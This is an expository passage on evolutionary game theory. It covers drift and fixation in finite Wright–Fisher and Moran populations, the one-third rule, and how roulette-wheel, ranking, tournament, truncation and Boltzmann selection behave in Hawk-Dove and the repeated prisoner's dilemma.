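Roulette-wheel selection is a Wright–Fisher process in which each spin picks a Hawk with the same probability p, the expected next share under the replicator map. The number of Hawks after N independent spins therefore has a binomial distribution with mean Np and variance Np(1 − p). Dividing the variance by N² gives the variance of the share, p(1 − p)/N. When selection is weak, p is close to the current share x, and the variance is about

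x(1 − x)/N

In Hawk-Dove with N = 100 and a share of 7/12 Hawks, the next generation will contain 58.3 Hawks on average. The standard deviation of the Hawk share is √(0.243/100) = 0.049, or about 4.9 Hawks, so about 95 per cent of the time the count will be between 49 and 68.

The following generation starts from wherever this one happened to end, but selection pulls the population back towards the mix. If the map has slope s at the equilibrium x*, the variance settles at about

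x*(1 − x*) / [N(1 − s²)]

With C = 26 the slope is 0.55, and the long-run standard deviation is 5.9 percentage points, not much more than the spread from one generation. With C = 350 the slope is 0.96 and the standard deviation is about 17 points. A large baseline makes the replicator equation more accurate in an infinite population, but it increases the effect of chance in a finite one. One unit of time in the equation corresponds to about C generations, and each generation adds noise, so the variance added per unit of time is proportional to C/N. Roulette-wheel selection therefore approaches the replicator equation only if N grows faster than C.

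### One replacement at a time

In the Moran process, the wheel picks one parent at a time, and a copy of that parent replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. N replacements correspond to one generation. In each replacement, the number of Hawks rises by one with probability x(1 − x)f_H/f̄ and falls by one with probability x(1 − x)f_D/f̄, where f_H and f_D are the fitnesses of Hawks and Doves.

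At the equilibrium, the probabilities of gaining and losing a Hawk both equal x(1 − x). One replacement then adds 2x(1 − x)/N² to the variance of the share, and N replacements add 2x(1 − x)/N, which is twice the Wright–Fisher variance. For N = 100, the standard deviation is about 7.0 Hawks instead of 4.9, before allowing for selection. The extra variance comes from random lifetimes. In the Moran process a member may die at the next step or survive for several generations, whereas under the roulette wheel every member lives for exactly one generation.

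Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, call the roulette wheel in earlier simulations equivalent to the Moran process. The two do favour the same strategy in every state, but their probabilities and waiting times differ. Consider a single Hawk in a very large population of Doves with C = 26. The Hawk's fitness is 76 and a Dove's is 41, so both deterministic rules predict that Hawks will spread. In the Moran process, the Hawk's line nevertheless dies out early with probability 41/76, or 54 per cent, a result that Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, derive for any such game. Under the roulette wheel, the Hawk has 76/41 = 1.85 copies on average, and their number follows a Poisson distribution. The probability q that the line dies out solves

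q = exp[1.85(q − 1)]

which gives about 25 per cent. Once there are a few dozen Hawks, early extinction becomes very unlikely under either process.

### Why a stable mix does not last

In any population with both types, all N spins of the wheel could land on Hawks, leaving no Doves to copy. The probability is p^N, which may be tiny but is never zero. Because every generation carries at least some minimum risk of losing a type, the population will eventually lose one. When one strategy takes over the whole population, population geneticists call it fixation. Without mutation, fixation is certain under the roulette wheel and in the Moran process, even if the game has an ESS with both strategies. An ESS resists small disturbances, but a long enough run of bad luck can still eliminate one of the strategies.

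When strategies earn the same payoff, as always-cooperate and tit-for-tat do in the absence of defectors, only chance changes their shares. Biologists call this drift. Under the roulette wheel, the expected value of x(1 − x) falls by a fraction 1/N per generation, so at N = 100 it drops to 37 per cent of its initial value after 100 generations. The average time to fixation is proportional to N. A population of 100 that starts with 7/12 of one type reaches fixation after about 136 generations on average under the roulette wheel and 68 in the Moran process.

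Selection can shorten or lengthen the wait. Antal and Scheuring calculate how long a single newcomer takes to take over in the Moran process, counting only the cases in which it succeeds. In a large population, the number of replacements depends on the game as follows:

| Game | Replacements until fixation |
|---|---|
| Both strategies always earn the same | N(N − 1) |
| One strategy always earns more | Proportional to N ln N |
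| Each strategy does best when common | Proportional to N ln N |
| Stable mix | Grows exponentially with N |

They also prove that the average time is the same whichever of the two strategies is the newcomer, although one may succeed far more often than the other.

For a stable mix, the waiting time grows exponentially with population size, at a rate that depends on the baseline. In Hawk-Dove, their formulas imply that each additional member multiplies the waiting time by about 1.24 when C = 26 and by about 1.015 when C = 350. The next table gives approximate results for a Moran population of 100 that starts at the equilibrium, counting 100 replacements as one generation.

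| Selection | Average wait in generations | Final population |
|---|---|---|
| C = 26 | About a billion | Almost always all Doves |
| C = 350 | About 135 | All Hawks nearly three times in four |
| None | 68 | All Hawks 58 per cent of the time |

With C = 350, the ESS roughly doubles how long the two types coexist, while with C = 26 they coexist for so long that nobody would ever see one of them die out.

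The baseline also changes the likely winner. With C = 26, a last Dove among Hawks has about 26 times their fitness, whereas a last Hawk among Doves has less than twice theirs, so Doves are much harder to eliminate. A large baseline makes these ratios similar, so the position of the equilibrium matters more, and at 7/12 Hawks it is closer to all Hawks than to all Doves. In very large populations, the likely outcome switches from all Doves to all Hawks when C is about 40. The replicator equation cannot predict this switch because it does not include the baseline.

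Chalub and Souza (2018), in *Fitness potentials and qualitative properties of the Wright-Fisher dynamics*, define a fitness potential by analogy with mechanics and use it to calculate how much work a type needs to reach fixation. In a game with a stable mix, chance must move the population against selection for either type to reach fixation, and the lower of the two potential barriers largely determines how long the mix survives.

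### From finite populations to the replicator equation

The deterministic rules can still be good approximations for a very long time. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, start from the probabilities that the number of users of a strategy rises or falls by one. The difference between these probabilities gives the average direction of change, and their sum gives the noise. For large N they obtain an equation of the form

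dx/dt = a(x) + b(x)ξ

where a(x) is the average change, ξ is random noise and b(x) is proportional to 1/√N.

As N grows without limit, the noise disappears and the Moran process leads to the adjusted replicator equation described earlier. Traulsen and colleagues obtain the standard replicator equation from a different process, in which one member compares average payoffs with another and copies that member's strategy with probability

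1/2 + (β/2)(difference in payoff)/(largest possible difference)

Here β, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of selection. Members with equal payoffs still copy each other half the time, so drift continues even at equilibrium. In simulations of a one-round prisoner's dilemma, averaged over a million runs, the variance in the share of defectors shrank in proportion to 1/N, as did the gap between the average share and the deterministic prediction.

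With two populations, finite size can reverse the direction of change. In the heads-or-tails game from the previous section, the standard replicator equation gives closed orbits around the equilibrium. Traulsen and colleagues found that with this copying rule, finite populations of any size instead drift away from the equilibrium on average. The adjusted equation gives an inward spiral, but the Moran process follows it only if the populations exceed a critical size, which is lower when selection is stronger. In smaller populations, noise outweighs the inward motion and they move outwards. *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* extends the analysis to any number of strategies and adds mutation, which stops fixation from being permanent.

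Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, prove how close a finite population stays to the deterministic path. They consider processes in which one individual at a time may change strategy. Over any fixed period, the probability that some share strays from the path by ε or more is at most

2m exp(−cε²N)

for large N, where m is the number of shares that can vary independently and c is a positive constant that does not depend on N. A population near an attractor, such as an asymptotically stable mix, typically stays there for a time that grows exponentially with N.

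Benaïm and Weibull also show that if individuals only imitate strategies already in use, and can always switch while more than one remains, the population ends up with one strategy. The two results are compatible because they concern different time scales. Over any fixed period, a large enough population will almost certainly follow the equation, but any given population will eventually leave the path. Physicists call such a long but temporary stay metastability. *Extinction scenarios in evolutionary processes* (2019) finds the same pattern in a Wright–Fisher process with several types. Under the conditions of its theorem, the population is near the equilibrium for almost all the time until the first type dies out.

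### The one-third rule

Chance can also help a strategy that selection opposes at first, such as tit-for-tat. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses the first round of every match and earns slightly less than they do. Under the replicator equation, tit-for-tat spreads only if its share starts above an unstable equilibrium x*. In a finite population, chance increases early on can carry its share past x*.

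Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, compare the probability of such a takeover with 1/N, the probability for a newcomer that has the same fitness as everyone else. If the newcomer's probability is higher, they say that selection favours its replacing the resident strategy. In the notation of this payoff matrix,

| | against A | against B |
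|---|---|---|
| A | a | b |
| B | c | d |

a single A player takes over a Moran population of B players with probability

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ_k Π_i g_i/f_i)

where f_i and g_i are the fitnesses of A and B when there are i A players. The product runs from i = 1 to k and the sum from k = 1 to N − 1. For sufficiently weak selection, ρ exceeds 1/N if

a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4)

In a large population this becomes a + 2b > c + 2d. When each strategy is the best reply to itself, the condition is equivalent to x* < 1/3, which is called the one-third rule.

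The number 1/3 comes from how long the population spends with each number of A players, which depends on drift when selection is very weak. Starting from one A player, a Moran population spends an average of N/i replacements with i A players, because most lines die out before they become common. During each of these replacements, selection changes the expected number of A players by an amount proportional to i(N − i) times A's payoff advantage. Multiplying this change by the time spent with i A players gives the payoff advantage a weight proportional to N − i, or to 1 − x, where x is A's share of the population. The average of x with this weight is 1/3. Since the payoff advantage is a straight-line function of x, its weighted average is its value at x = 1/3. Selection therefore benefits A overall if A would earn more than B in a population with one-third A players.

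Nowak and colleagues apply the rule to the repeated prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In a population of three, selection favours tit-for-tat replacing always-defect only if matches last more than 10.5 rounds on average. The threshold falls to 6.75 rounds in a population of four and 3 rounds in a large population. Very small populations are unfavourable to tit-for-tat because a cooperator helps its own competitors.

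With ten rounds, x* is 1/17, well below one-third. If payoffs are totals per match and C = 1,000, a single tit-for-tat player among 99 defectors takes over with a probability of about 1.2 per cent, compared with 1 per cent under drift alone. Tit-for-tat is "favoured by selection" here only in the sense that it is more likely to take over than a neutral newcomer, although it still usually fails.

The rule holds for the Wright–Fisher process too, but *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* points out that one has to make selection weak before making the population large. If C stays fixed while N grows, selection against the first few A players becomes too strong for drift to overcome. Taylor and colleagues give an example without a baseline, with payoffs a = 2.9, b = 1.8, c = 2.2 and d = 2, so that x* = 2/9. Selection favours A replacing B only when the population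 has between 10 and 76 members. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* also suggests that no similar rule may hold when the population size fluctuates.

Because of these results, Nowak and colleagues propose a stricter definition of stability, ESS_N. A strategy is an ESS_N in a population of size N if a single newcomer has lower fitness than the residents and takes over with probability below 1/N. Always-defect is an ESS in the ten-round game, but under weak selection it is not an ESS_N in any population of four or more. Molina and Earn (2021) note that the probability of a takeover depends on the selection process, so a strategy can be an ESS_N under one process but not another.

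### Does an ESS predict a finite simulation?

In three papers published between 1995 and 1998, Fogel and colleagues started finite Hawk-Dove populations exactly at the ESS and found that they moved away from it. They concluded that evolutionary game theory loses its predictive power in finite populations. Some of their experiments used truncation selection, which copies only the top-scoring members and disrupts the mix even in an infinite population. In others, which used roulette-wheel selection, the average share of Hawks differed from 7/12 by a small but statistically significant amount.

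Ficici and Pollack (2000), in *Effects of Finite Populations on Evolutionary Stable Strategies*, accept that the deviation exists but dispute the conclusion. They first point out that Fogel and colleagues did not let players meet themselves. A Hawk therefore faces one fewer Hawk than a Dove does, and in a population of size N the two types earn the same when there are 7N/12 + 2/3 Hawks. For N = 60, the equilibrium is 35.67 Hawks, but Fogel and colleagues compared their results with 35, the value derived for an infinite population.

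Ficici and Pollack removed this complication from their own experiment by having each player meet every player, including itself. Payoffs had no noise and C was 26. They chose five population sizes divisible by 12, so that exactly 7/12 of the players could start as Hawks. They ran each population for 2,000 generations, repeated this 100 times for each size and averaged the share of Hawks. The last column converts the difference between that average and 7/12 (58.33 per cent) into a number of Hawks.

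| N | Average share of Hawks | Predicted share | Hawks below 7/12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57.82% | 57.80% | 0.31 |
| 120 | 58.07% | 58.08% | 0.32 |
| 300 | 58.23% | 58.23% | 0.31 |
| 600 | 58.29% | 58.28% | 0.28 |
| 900 | 58.30% | 58.30% | 0.32 |

All five averages differ significantly from 7/12, but the shortfall is about a third of one Hawk at every population size. For comparison, the standard deviation from one generation of spins is 3.8 Hawks when N = 60. The test could detect such a small difference only because each average covers 200,000 generations.

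Ficici and Pollack attribute the shortfall to the shape of the replicator map. Chance pushes the population above and below the equilibrium about equally, but the population takes longer to return from below, so it spends more time there. To predict the size of the effect, they treat each possible number of Hawks as a state and use the binomial distribution to calculate the probability of moving from any state to any other. Applying these probabilities 100 times gives the predicted shares in the table, and none of the observed averages differs significantly from its prediction.

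They wrongly treat the expected share after 100 generations as an approximation to its limit after infinite time. In that limit the population contains only one type, so the expected share is the probability that this type is Hawk, which need not be near 58 per cent. The predicted shares instead describe the long metastable period in which the population stays near the mix. For these populations that period lasts far longer than 2,000 generations, so the mistake does not affect the comparison with the simulations.

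The ESS therefore predicts the long-run average in these experiments very well, but it predicts the state of a small population in any one generation much less precisely. It does not predict when the mix will end.

Tiňo, Chong and Yao (2012), in *Complex Co-Evolutionary Dynamics*, revive the doubts for other selection rules. They ask whether a path with small errors, such as those from a finite population or a computer's rounding, always stays close to some exact path of the infinite population, a property called shadowing. They prove that games with a stable mix lack this property under truncation, tournament, linear ranking and one further rule. Under these rules, a population exactly at the equilibrium stays there, but one right next to it jumps a substantial distance. A path with errors can therefore stay at the equilibrium for a while and then leave, which no exact path can do.

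The proof does not apply to fitness-proportional selection, because the replicator map has no such jump. Even for the other rules, Tiňo and colleagues go further than the theorem when they conclude that lessons from infinite populations cannot be transferred to finite ones. Failure of shadowing means only that some path with errors has no error-free path that stays close to it, so typical paths and long-run averages may still be accurate.

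### Noise from the wheel and noise from payoffs

Stochastic universal sampling, which James Baker introduced in 1987, makes a small population follow the replicator map more closely. It uses the single spin with N equally spaced pointers described earlier. If all the Hawks' slices are next to each other, the number of Hawks in the next generation is the expected number rounded up or down. Its standard deviation is at most 0.5, compared with 4.9 for repeated spins when N = 100. At the equilibrium, every member has the same fitness and receives exactly one copy, so the proportions stay the same.

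Ficici and Pollack found that with stochastic universal sampling, the population reaches the ESS, to the nearest whole number of Hawks, from any mixed start. With N = 100, the average no longer differed significantly from 7/12. The method also prevents fixation in Hawk-Dove. A single remaining Hawk or Dove has above-average fitness, so its expected number of copies is above one and it always receives at least one. The method is therefore useful for approximating an infinite population but unsuitable for studying drift.

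Stochastic universal sampling does not remove noise in the payoffs. So far, each member has earned its average payoff against the whole population. In many simulations, members meet only a few opponents, so some Hawks meet more Doves than others by chance. Suppose each member independently meets k random opponents and its slice is C plus its average payoff against them. Near the equilibrium with C = 26, this raises the variance of the next share of Hawks by about 58/k per cent with repeated spins. For N = 100, the standard deviation rises from 4.9 to 6.2 Hawks if k = 1, but only to 5.1 if k = 10. With stochastic universal sampling and k = 1, payoff noise alone still causes a standard deviation of about 3.7 Hawks.

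Random outcomes within each fight add more noise. In some of Fogel and colleagues' experiments, one Hawk in each fight between Hawks received 50 and the other −100, instead of −25 each. If members have only one encounter per generation, the baseline C must then exceed 100 to keep every slice positive. The larger baseline reduces the effect of each payoff, so the variance rises by only about 18 per cent with C = 101. It also slows the return to equilibrium.

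## Can other selection rules stand in for fitness-proportional selection?

Other selection rules can replace fitness-proportional selection when a population is converging on a single strategy. Of the common alternatives, only Boltzmann selection can also maintain a mix of strategies, such as 7/12 Hawks, and only if its selection pressure is low. This matters because many evolutionary algorithms no longer use fitness-proportional selection.

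### Why programmers left the wheel

Fitness-proportional selection weakens as fitness values become proportionally closer. In a population split evenly between strings of fitness 1 and strings of fitness 2, each of the better strings gets 1.33 copies on average. Late in a run the values may be 101 and 102, and the better strings then average only 1.005 copies each, so survival depends largely on chance. Early in a run the selection pressure can be too high. One string of fitness 50 among 99 strings of fitness 1 gets about 34 copies on average, and the population loses much of its variety before crossover can recombine it.

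The second complaint is that fitness-proportional selection depends on the scale of the scores. Adding 100 to every score turns fitnesses of 1 and 2 into 101 and 102, so the two strings are selected at almost the same rate, although the better one is still better by the same amount. Rules that use only the order of the scores avoid both problems.

In a game, however, it helps if selection weakens as payoffs converge. Strategies earn nearly equal payoffs when the population is close to a mixed equilibrium, and a rule that selects just as strongly there as elsewhere will push the population past it.

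The main alternatives work as follows.

| Rule | One generation |
|---|---|
| Truncation | Sort the members by payoff. Replace the worst fraction t with copies of the best fraction t. |
| (μ, λ) selection | Let μ parents produce λ offspring. Keep the best μ offspring as the next parents. |
| Linear ranking | Sort the members by payoff and spin a wheel whose slices depend on position in the list. |
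| Tournament | Draw a few members at random and copy the best of them. Repeat until the new population is full. |
| Boltzmann | Spin a wheel whose slices are proportional to exp(δ × payoff). |

Boltzmann selection is the exponential-weights rule from earlier sections, and δ is its selection pressure.

### Hawks and Doves under the other rules

Ficici, Melnik and Pollack's *A game-theoretic and dynamical-systems analysis of selection methods in coevolution* (2005) compares these rules with fitness-proportional selection in infinite populations, extending work they presented in 2000. The games have two strategies and a stable mixed equilibrium. No rule in the table except Boltzmann selection reached that equilibrium at any selection pressure. Neither did (μ + λ) selection, in which parents compete with their own offspring for survival.

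In Hawk-Dove, truncation produced all Hawks, chaos or cycles, depending on the fraction replaced, t. Tiňo and colleagues give formulas for these rules that can be used to work out where each outcome occurs. As long as the share of Hawks is not too close to 0 or 1, truncation raises it by t when Hawks earn more and lowers it by t when Doves do. With t = 10 per cent, a population that starts with 50 per cent Hawks alternates between 50 and 60 per cent forever.

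If t is between 1/3 and 5/12, a small difference between two populations at least doubles every two generations until the equilibrium lies between them, and the shares behave chaotically. Above 5/12, almost every population ends up all Hawks. With t = 45 per cent, for example, a population can go from 39 per cent Hawks to 78, then 56, then 100. In the last step, Doves make up 44 per cent of the population and earn slightly less than Hawks, so the worst 45 per cent includes every Dove, and copies of Hawks replace them all.

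Under (μ, λ) selection, the outcome depends on μ/λ, the fraction of offspring that survive. The dynamics are chaotic when this fraction is above 7/12. When it is lower, one strategy takes over, and below 5/12 either strategy can do so. For example, when only the best quarter survive, a population with 58 per cent Hawks becomes all Hawks in one generation, while one with 59 per cent becomes all Doves. Neither an all-Hawk nor an all-Dove population is a Nash equilibrium.

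Linear ranking produces a two-generation cycle. In the version that Ficici and colleagues analysed, each user of the better strategy is twice as likely to be selected as each user of the other. The odds of Hawks to Doves therefore double when Hawks earn more and halve when Doves do. A population that starts with equal numbers alternates between 50 and 67 per cent Hawks. Other starting shares lead to other pairs, always with odds that differ by a factor of two.

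Under tournaments of two, the share of Hawks in this game varies chaotically. From 50 per cent, the next six shares are 75, 56, 81, 65, 43 and 67 per cent.

Chaos can also mislead a programmer about whether an algorithm has found the equilibrium. Tiňo and colleagues consider a Hawk-Dove game in which an injury subtracts twice as much from a player's payoff as the prize adds, so Hawks make up exactly half the population at equilibrium. If each parent has two offspring and the fitter half survive, each generation deletes the first binary digit of the share of Hawks. Someone who knows the share to 20 binary digits, or about one part in a million, therefore knows nothing about its value 20 generations later.

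Ordinary computer arithmetic stores a limited number of binary digits and fills the gap at the end with zeros. After a few dozen generations, the only nonzero digit left is a 1 in the first binary place, which represents one half, and the simulated population stays there. The program appears to have converged on the equilibrium from almost any start, although almost every population would have kept moving under exact arithmetic.

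### Why ranks cannot hold a mix

At a mixed equilibrium, such as 7/12 Hawks, the strategies earn the same payoff. Just below that share, Hawks earn slightly more than Doves, and just above it they earn slightly less. A population can settle there only if the change in shares shrinks to zero as the payoff difference does. A rule that uses only the order of the payoffs doesn't meet this condition, because a lead of 0.001 has the same effect as a lead of 50.

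The next table shows the share of Hawks one generation after it was just below or just above 58.3 per cent.

| Rule | From just below | From just above |
|---|---|---|
| Roulette wheel or Boltzmann | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Truncation, t = 10% | 68.3% | 48.3% |
| Linear ranking | 73.7% | 41.2% |
| Tournament of two | 82.6% | 34.0% |
| (μ, λ) selection, best half | 100% | 16.7% |

Mutation shrinks this jump but does not remove it. If a fraction m of each type turns into the other type each generation, the gap between the two columns is multiplied by 1 − 2m.

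Linear ranking keeps the population closer to the equilibrium when selection pressure is weaker. If the slices differ by 10 per cent instead of 100, the population still alternates between two shares, but both are within about 2.4 percentage points of the equilibrium. In a population of 100, the random scatter from one generation of spins has a standard deviation of 4.9 points, which would hide such a cycle. A modeller who needs only the approximate mix could therefore use a weak ranking rule, although a population that starts far from the equilibrium would approach it slowly.

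Noise in the payoffs also removes the jump, though it can move the equilibrium. Suppose each member plays one opponent and then enters tournaments of two with the payoff from that encounter. A Hawk that met a Dove earned 50 and beats any Dove, while a Hawk that met another Hawk earned −25 and loses to any Dove. A Hawk therefore beats a Dove with probability 1 − x, and the next share of Hawks is

x′ = x² + 2x(1 − x)²

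This map is smooth and has a stable rest point, but at 1/2 rather than 7/12. As with the imitators who always copy someone more successful, the tournament's outcome does not depend on how much each winner won by. If every member plays more opponents and averages the results, payoffs are measured more accurately and the rest point moves towards 7/12, but the tournament also separates the two types more sharply, which can make the rest point unstable. By a normal approximation, this happens at roughly 40 opponents per member.

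### The Boltzmann threshold

Boltzmann selection uses the size of the payoff difference, so it has no jump at the equilibrium, but it can still overshoot. Each generation of Hawk-Dove multiplies a small deviation from the equilibrium by 1 − 14.58δ, by the earlier stability test for exponential weights. The deviation shrinks if δ is below 2/14.58, or about 0.137, and every population that contains both types then converges to the equilibrium.

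This agrees with Ficici and colleagues' general finding that Boltzmann selection reaches a mixed equilibrium only when selection pressure is low enough, and otherwise produces limit cycles or chaos. The table below compares one pressure below the Hawk-Dove threshold with two above it. The last column shows the map's trajectory starting from 60 per cent Hawks.

| δ | Deviation multiplied by | Share of Hawks |
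|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.27 | Settles at 58.3% |
| 0.2 | −1.92 | Ends up alternating between 21% and 96% |
| 0.5 | −6.29 | 48%, 96%, 0.03%, 99.99%, 4%, … |

In a finite population, swings as wide as those at 0.5 would soon eliminate one of the types.

The threshold depends on the units of payoff. If every payoff were ten times as large, δ would have to stay below 0.0137. In a repeated game with w = 0.9, a programmer who switches from average payoffs per round to totals per match must divide δ by ten to get the same behaviour. Boltzmann selection only partly answers the complaint about scale, because adding a constant to the scores has no effect on it but multiplying them does.

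A programmer can still choose δ so that Boltzmann selection matches roulette-wheel selection near an equilibrium. If the average payoff there is π̄* and the roulette wheel uses baseline C, the two rules correct deviations at the same rate when δ = 1/(C + π̄*). For Hawk-Dove with C = 26, this δ is 0.031, less than a quarter of the threshold.

### Two populations and pure equilibria

Ficici and colleagues base their warning on a single population with no mutation and an equilibrium with more than one strategy. They contrast the failures of other selection rules with fitness-proportional selection, whose attractors they say are always Nash equilibria. This is true for their two-strategy games, but Weissing found stable limit cycles under the replicator map with three strategies, so fitness-proportional selection doesn't guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium either.

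*A game-theoretic investigation of selection methods in two-population coevolution* (Ficici, 2006) extends the comparison of the wheel, linear ranking, truncation and (μ, λ) selection to two populations that play against each other. Adding a second population changes which equilibria are stable. If every Hawk-Dove contest is between members of different populations, the mix of 7/12 Hawks in both is unstable under the replicator equation. Almost every starting mix leads to one population of Hawks and one of Doves, where any individual that switched strategy would earn less.

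Rank-based rules can stay at such an equilibrium, because the better strategy in each population is well ahead, but they may fail to reach it. Suppose linear ranking starts with 50 per cent Hawks in one population and 55 per cent in the other. Hawks earn more in both, so both odds double and the shares become 67 and 71 per cent. Doves then earn more in both, and the shares return to 50 and 55. The two populations keep repeating this cycle, whereas under the replicator equation the small difference between them would grow until they specialised.

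Recent theory is more favourable to these rules when the target is a pure equilibrium. It concerns coevolutionary algorithms, in which a member's score depends on the other members it meets, usually in a second, competing population. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, ask whether such an algorithm keeps a strict equilibrium after finding it. In a strict equilibrium, any player who deviates on their own does worse. They consider all possible pairs of one member from each population. They call an algorithm stable at level g if, once a fraction g of these pairs are at the equilibrium, the fraction very probably stays above g for a time that grows exponentially with population size.

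One of the rules they analyse is pairwise dominance. The algorithm draws two pairs, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂). It copies the first pair if x₁ does at least as well as x₂ against y₁, and y₁ does at least as well as y₂ against x₁. Otherwise it copies the second pair. The rule looks only at which payoff is higher, yet it keeps a unique strict equilibrium if mutation leaves both members of a copied pair unchanged with a probability above

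1/(3√g − 2g)²

This bound has a minimum of 64/81, or about 0.79, at g = 9/16. For long strings of 0s and 1s, that allows an average of about 0.12 flipped symbols per string. Genetic algorithms commonly average one flip per string, which leaves both members unchanged only 14 per cent of the time. If g is 1/4 or less, the bound is at least 1 and no mutation rate satisfies it, so a newly discovered equilibrium strategy has no general guarantee of surviving.

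Benford and Lehre prove that some games require a mutation rate this low, but others allow a higher one. They tested the rule and a tournament rule on three zero-sum games, with populations of 10,000 and 25 runs for each combination of settings. The observed boundary between stable and unstable runs differed from game to game but always lay between the theoretical limits.

Their tournament rule scores each candidate by its worst result against a random sample of opponents. In zero-sum games with ten candidates and ten opponents per tournament, their formula allows mutation to cause an average of up to about 0.73 flips per string. Strong selection protects a pure equilibrium from mutation here, although it destroys a mixed one.

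Lehre and Lin (2025) study how long an algorithm takes to first find a pure equilibrium in zero-sum games that players can only win or lose. One population contains designs and the other contains tests, and both are strings of n symbols. A design passes a test if it has at least as many 1s as the test, and the only feedback is whether it passes. The equilibrium is therefore a design and a test made entirely of 1s.

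With large populations and a low mutation rate, pairwise dominance very probably finds the equilibrium in time polynomial in n. Versions that keep only one design and one test very probably need exponential time, because most changes do not affect the result and the pair drifts at random. No test stops the perfect design, so the equilibrium is not strict and Benford and Lehre's guarantee of retention does not apply.

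### Two rules in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Meuleau and Lattaud (1996), in *The artificial evolution of cooperation*, compared fitness-proportional with elitist selection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their elitist rule, (μ + λ) selection, adds new members by mutation and then removes the worst members until the population is back to its original size. They included mutation under both rules, unlike the Hawk-Dove comparison.

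The strategy set contains every strategy that chooses a first move and then responds only to the outcome of the previous round. Each round has four possible outcomes, so a strategy consists of five choices, which gives 32 strategies. In the main runs, matches lasted exactly 30 rounds, with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Because no strategy can count rounds, none can defect only in the last one. Each player earns 60 points per match if both always cooperate and 30 if both always defect.

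With so few strategies, Meuleau and Lattaud could follow the exact shares in an infinite population. Under both rules, low mutation led to cooperation. The most common strategy was grim trigger, which they call the Retaliator. It cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the match. When they removed it, tit-for-tat took its place, though more slowly, and when they removed both, cooperation did not emerge.

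More mutation had different effects under the two rules. Under fitness-proportional selection, the average score fell gradually, from 58.8 when 2.5 per cent of members mutated in each generation to 53.9 when 10 per cent did. Under elitist selection, the population cooperated fully until there were about 2.06 mutants for every existing member, then switched to full defection. Meuleau and Lattaud attribute the sudden change to the harshness of a rule that always keeps the top scorers. Mutation was measured as the probability that a member changes under the first rule and as the ratio of new members to old under the second, so the results do not show which rule tolerates more mutation.

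The results also depended on how strategies could mutate. In the runs just described, any strategy could mutate into any other. When a mutation could change only one of the five choices, fitness-proportional selection still led to an equilibrium, with slightly different shares, but elitist selection produced a lasting cycle among the Retaliator, tit-for-tat and sometimes other strategies that never defect first.

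Elitist selection did have one practical advantage. It needed a population of only 8 to reproduce the behaviour of an infinite one, while fitness-proportional selection needed 96. Meuleau and Lattaud had expected fitness-proportional selection to need more members, but not so many more.

They emphasise that the choice of rule had little effect on the emergence of cooperation, and their results at low mutation rates support this. In most of these runs a single strategy came to dominate, so the elitist rule did not have to balance several strategies with equal payoffs. Their conclusion also depends on the payoffs. With T = 41, R = 21, P = 20, S = 0 and matches of only 11 rounds, mutual cooperation earns barely more than mutual defection, and the population kept defecting.

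## What do the two rules predict in the repeated prisoner's dilemma?

With a fixed set of strategies, replicator dynamics and fitness-proportional selection usually lead a large population to the same outcome in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When the strategies are always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat, defectors win under both rules or under neither, whatever the baseline fitness C. The rules differ in how fast the population changes and how far defectors spread before they collapse.

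### Tit-for-tat against defectors

We use the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, with w = 0.9, so a match lasts ten rounds on average. The earlier formulas give the totals below. For example, tit-for-tat earns S + wP/(1 − w) = 9 per match against always-defect.

| | against always-cooperate | against always-defect | against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Always-defect | 50 | 10 | 14 |
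| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Suppose first that the population contains only tit-for-tat and always-defect players, with a share x playing tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat earns 9 + 21x on average and always-defect earns 10 + 4x, so tit-for-tat leads by 17x − 1. Under either rule, tit-for-tat therefore spreads if its share is above the threshold of 1/17, or about 5.9 per cent, and dies out if its share is below it.

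Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, uses the same payoffs and w but gets a threshold of 1/21, because he considers a small cluster of tit-for-tat newcomers who meet each other more often than they would by chance. The defectors around them almost never meet a newcomer, so they earn only 10. In a randomly mixed population, defectors earn 14 whenever they meet a tit-for-tat player, which raises the threshold to 1/17.

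Here is one generation by hand, starting from x = 0.1 with no baseline. Tit-for-tat earns 11.1, always-defect earns 10.4, and the population average is 10.47. The next share of tit-for-tat is

0.1 × 11.1 / 10.47 = 0.1060

Under the replicator equation, the share grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.063 per unit of time. One generation lasts 1/10.47 of a unit, so the share grows by the same 0.006 per generation.

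Tit-for-tat spreads slowly at first because nine in ten opponents are defectors. Its advantage grows as tit-for-tat players meet each other more often, and its share reaches 14.6 per cent after five generations, 30.8 per cent after ten and 82.3 per cent after fifteen.

The threshold depends heavily on how long matches last. For these payoffs it is (1 − w)/(3w − 1), which is 1/197 at w = 0.99 and 1/3 at w = 2/3. At w = 1/2 or below, defectors always win. Axelrod shows that w must be at least 2/3 for tit-for-tat to resist every strategy, because in shorter matches a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating does better against tit-for-tat than another tit-for-tat player does. At w = 0.9, the alternating player earns 26.3 against tit-for-tat, while tit-for-tat players earn 30 from each other.

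### Totals, averages and the baseline

The matrix above contains totals per match. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* uses averages per round, which makes the same baseline ten times as large relative to the payoffs. The next table shows how this slows the spread of tit-for-tat from a starting share of 10 per cent.

| Payoffs used | C | Share of tit-for-tat after one generation | Generations until tit-for-tat has a majority |
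|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 0 | 10.60% | 13 |
| Totals per match | 10 | 10.31% | about 22 |
| Averages per round | 10 | 10.06% | about 107 |

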